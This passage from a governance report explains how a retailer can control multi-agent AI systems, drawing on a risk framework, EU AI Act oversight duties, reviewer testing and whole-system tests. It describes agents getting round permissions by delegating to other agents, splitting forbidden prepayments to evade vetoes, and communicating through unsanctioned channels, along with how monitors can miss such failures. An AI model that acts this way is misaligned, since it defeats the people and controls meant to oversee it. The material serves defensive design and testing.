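|---|---|---|
| The unit that proposed the order | Purchasing weighs losses before it proposes anything | Purchasing could not have known about the inquiry |
| The unit that failed to block it | Legal checks suppliers carefully | Legal has a reason to block almost everything |
| The person who approved it | One person compares the benefit with the harm | That person may have had no time or information to find the fault |
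| All of them equally | The departments may find it easy to accept | Each may leave precautions to the others |
| One owner of the whole process | Someone is responsible for the gaps between departments | The owner needs authority over several department heads |

When departments share losses equally, a precaution that is worthwhile for the company can be unattractive to each of them. Suppose an extra supplier check would cost one department 3,000 euros and save the company 7,500 euros on average. With three departments, the one that pays for the check would receive only 2,500 euros of the savings, so none of them has a reason to pay.

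The retailer can avoid this by making each party responsible for what it controls. Purchasing is responsible for the accuracy of its proposal, and legal for its supplier checks and risk estimates. An executive who overrides a veto is responsible for accepting the risk. A process owner is responsible for the rest, such as a missing reviewer or two rules that conflict. This fits the experiments with software teams, in which naming one safety lead worked better than making every programmer responsible.

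Legal should also answer for wrongful blocks. The person who gives the final approval should answer for a fault only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse the order. The AI systems cannot take over any of this responsibility.

### The Risks and Controls framework

Many of the controls above come from the framework by Reid and colleagues, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and published on 10 August 2026. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The framework and the department's August report are the same work and should count as one piece of evidence. The department's earlier report, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), is a separate work by Gradient Institute that identified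 six ways groups of agents can fail.

The 2026 framework separates risk factors from failure modes. A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely. A company can have several and still operate successfully. Reid and colleagues list ten risk factors for agents under one organisation's control.

| Risk factor | Possible failure | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange free text | They misunderstand one another or leak data | Forms with fixed fields |
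| No agent checks the result against the overall task | Errors spread unnoticed | A final check against the original request |
| Agents share a model | They agree on the same wrong answer | Different models and prompts |
| Agents tend to conform | A group reinforces a mistake | Votes cast before agents see the others' answers |
| Developers train models to serve one user at a time | One person's data reaches another | A separate context for each person and task |
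| An agent interprets an instruction differently from what its author meant | It exceeds its authority | A request for clarification before it acts |
| Agents delegate work to other agents | An agent gets something done that it has no permission to do | A new permission check at each sensitive step |
| Information about a decision is spread across agents | Nobody can find the cause of a harm | A log of the whole chain |
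| Agents work faster than people can review | People approve without checking | A limit on each reviewer's load |
| Some behaviour appears only in groups | Tests of single agents miss it | A test of the assembled system |

In computer security, the delegation failure is known as the confused deputy problem. For example, purchasing's agent has no permission to make payments, so it asks finance's agent, which does, to pay a supplier. Finance's agent treats the request as authorised. The payment program has to check that the payment was originally authorised, because a request from another agent does not prove it.

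The framework groups controls by when they work. Prevention controls, such as fixed forms, make a failure less likely. Recovery controls, such as rollbacks, limit the damage once a failure has begun. A company with only prevention controls would have no plan if one of them failed. Assurance activities test whether these controls work, and foundational controls, such as identities and logs, support the others.

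One organisation normally controls all of its departments' systems, but Reid and colleagues note that a division or even a team can count as a governing unit of its own. If purchasing and legal each control their own systems and nobody has authority over both, the company resembles a federation, and the departments need to agree on shared rules, logs and shutdowns. A company can quickly check whether it is in this position by asking who could stop all of its agents at short notice.

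The framework describes a selection of risks and controls, leaves the choice to each organisation and draws on existing research and consultation instead of new experiments. It therefore gives no measured effect for most of the combinations a company might choose. Reid and colleagues also identify four open problems:

- Researchers lack good methods for testing whole groups of agents, whose behaviour changes as they adapt to one another.
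- Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent.
- Future models may stop reasoning in language that people can read.
- Companies seldom publish failures that they discover internally.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Some systems built into regulated products also count. The retailer's purchasing system would probably not be high-risk, but a human resources system that ranks job applicants probably would be.

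The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
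- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

A person must be able to override a rejection, so the retailer could not let its human resources system make the final decision on an applicant.

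The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

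These duties do not apply yet. According to an article in the National Law Review, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for systems built into regulated products.

Both articles concern individual high-risk systems and do not mention chains of systems. But one provision requires a deployer that controls the data going into a high-risk system to make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the warehouse's system sent performance records to the human resources system, the retailer would have to check those records, even if the warehouse's system were not high-risk.

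Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because a provider can warn about over-reliance, but the retailer deploying the system decides how much time reviewers have for each case.

### How well people review AI decisions

Doubts about human review at high volume come mostly from general research on people and automation. Citing that research, Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated approval requests also tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills to find errors. Chan and colleagues add that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complex. Neither work reports how often people catch agents' errors, so the retailer would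 have to measure this itself.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The share of correct decisions would be a misleading measure, because if 2 percent of actions are harmful, a person who approves everything without looking is right 98 percent of the time. The payment program has to recognise the planted orders so that it never pays them, but the reviewers must not be able to tell them from real ones.

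Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what people catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have enough time. Suppose reviewers with an hour per case find 45 of 50 planted errors, while a similar group at the normal pace finds 30. Most of the difference is probably due to the workload. Reviewers would need better information or training to catch the five errors that the unhurried group missed. Fifty cases give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 errors could have a true rate from about 67 to 89 percent.

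The company can use the results to set a limit on each reviewer's load, with lower limits for riskier cases. Reid and colleagues recommend also tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they override the system. When the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle minor, reversible actions, so that people see the unusual and irreversible ones. People should also keep making some decisions by themselves to maintain their skills.

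Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will eventually catch problems better than people do. An AI monitor could then examine every case and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But a cheaper monitor may miss more problems, and one that runs on the same model as the agents may share their errors. The retailer should therefore test the monitor with planted errors too.

### Testing the whole system

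Agents that pass their own tests can still fail when they work together, so the retailer has to test the whole system, including its payment program and human reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in an isolated copy with few agents and limited actions, then adding complexity as confidence grows. Testers should introduce faults and record whether the system stops them from spreading, makes them worse or recovers.

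| Test | Example | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted violation | Purchasing splits a forbidden prepayment into two | The payment program stops both parts |
| Sound action | Purchasing reorders shelf labels | The order goes through without delay |
| Silent reviewer | Legal's system stops answering | Prepayments wait, shelf labels do not, and a person receives an alert |
| Conflicting vetoes | No delivery plan suits finance, the supplier and the warehouse | The revision loop ends at its limit and the right person receives the case |
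| Faulty message | An order reaches finance without a payment date | Finance's system asks for the date |
| Late change | Purchasing raises the amount after approval | The approval no longer counts |
| Shutdown | A person stops purchasing's system halfway through an order | Its helper agents stop and finance releases the reserved cash |

The company should decide on the correct result before each test. A violation that the system blocks for the wrong reason should count as a partial failure, because a slightly different case might get through.

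No company can test every combination of working and failing systems. If each of four systems can work normally, give no answer or give a wrong answer, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. With 17 systems, there are 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so one successful test is weak evidence. Even if the system stops all of 100 planted violations, it could still miss up to 3 percent of violations in the long run. The retailer should therefore focus most of its tests on the actions that could cost it the most, such as large prepayments.

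Testers also have to check that the systems cannot communicate outside the approved channels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Testers can look for such a channel by putting a harmless invented name into the legal department's confidential files and searching for it in every other system's records.

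Before any system gets a veto, the retailer can run a trial in which the reviewing systems record verdicts on real orders but cannot block them. Staff decide as before, without seeing the verdicts. The trial lets the company observe what happens to orders that a system would have blocked, which it cannot do in normal operation.

Suppose legal's system would have blocked 60 of 1,000 orders. Staff refused 15 of these for their own reasons and approved the other 45, of which 43 turned out well. Blocking those 43 would have been a mistake, so at most 17 of the 60 blocks, or 28 percent, would have been justified. The company cannot calculate a more exact figure because it never learns how the 15 refused orders would have turned out.

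A short trial shows little about missed errors. If 2 percent of orders are harmful, 100 orders will include two harmful ones on average and have a 13 percent chance of including none. The trial also cannot show how purchasing's system would respond to refusals, because that system never receives any. After the trial, the retailer could first let legal's system place short holds on orders and watch whether purchasing starts splitting payments or submitting them late. It could then allow binding vetoes for one kind of action at a time, and repeat the planted tests whenever it changes a model, an instruction or a veto.
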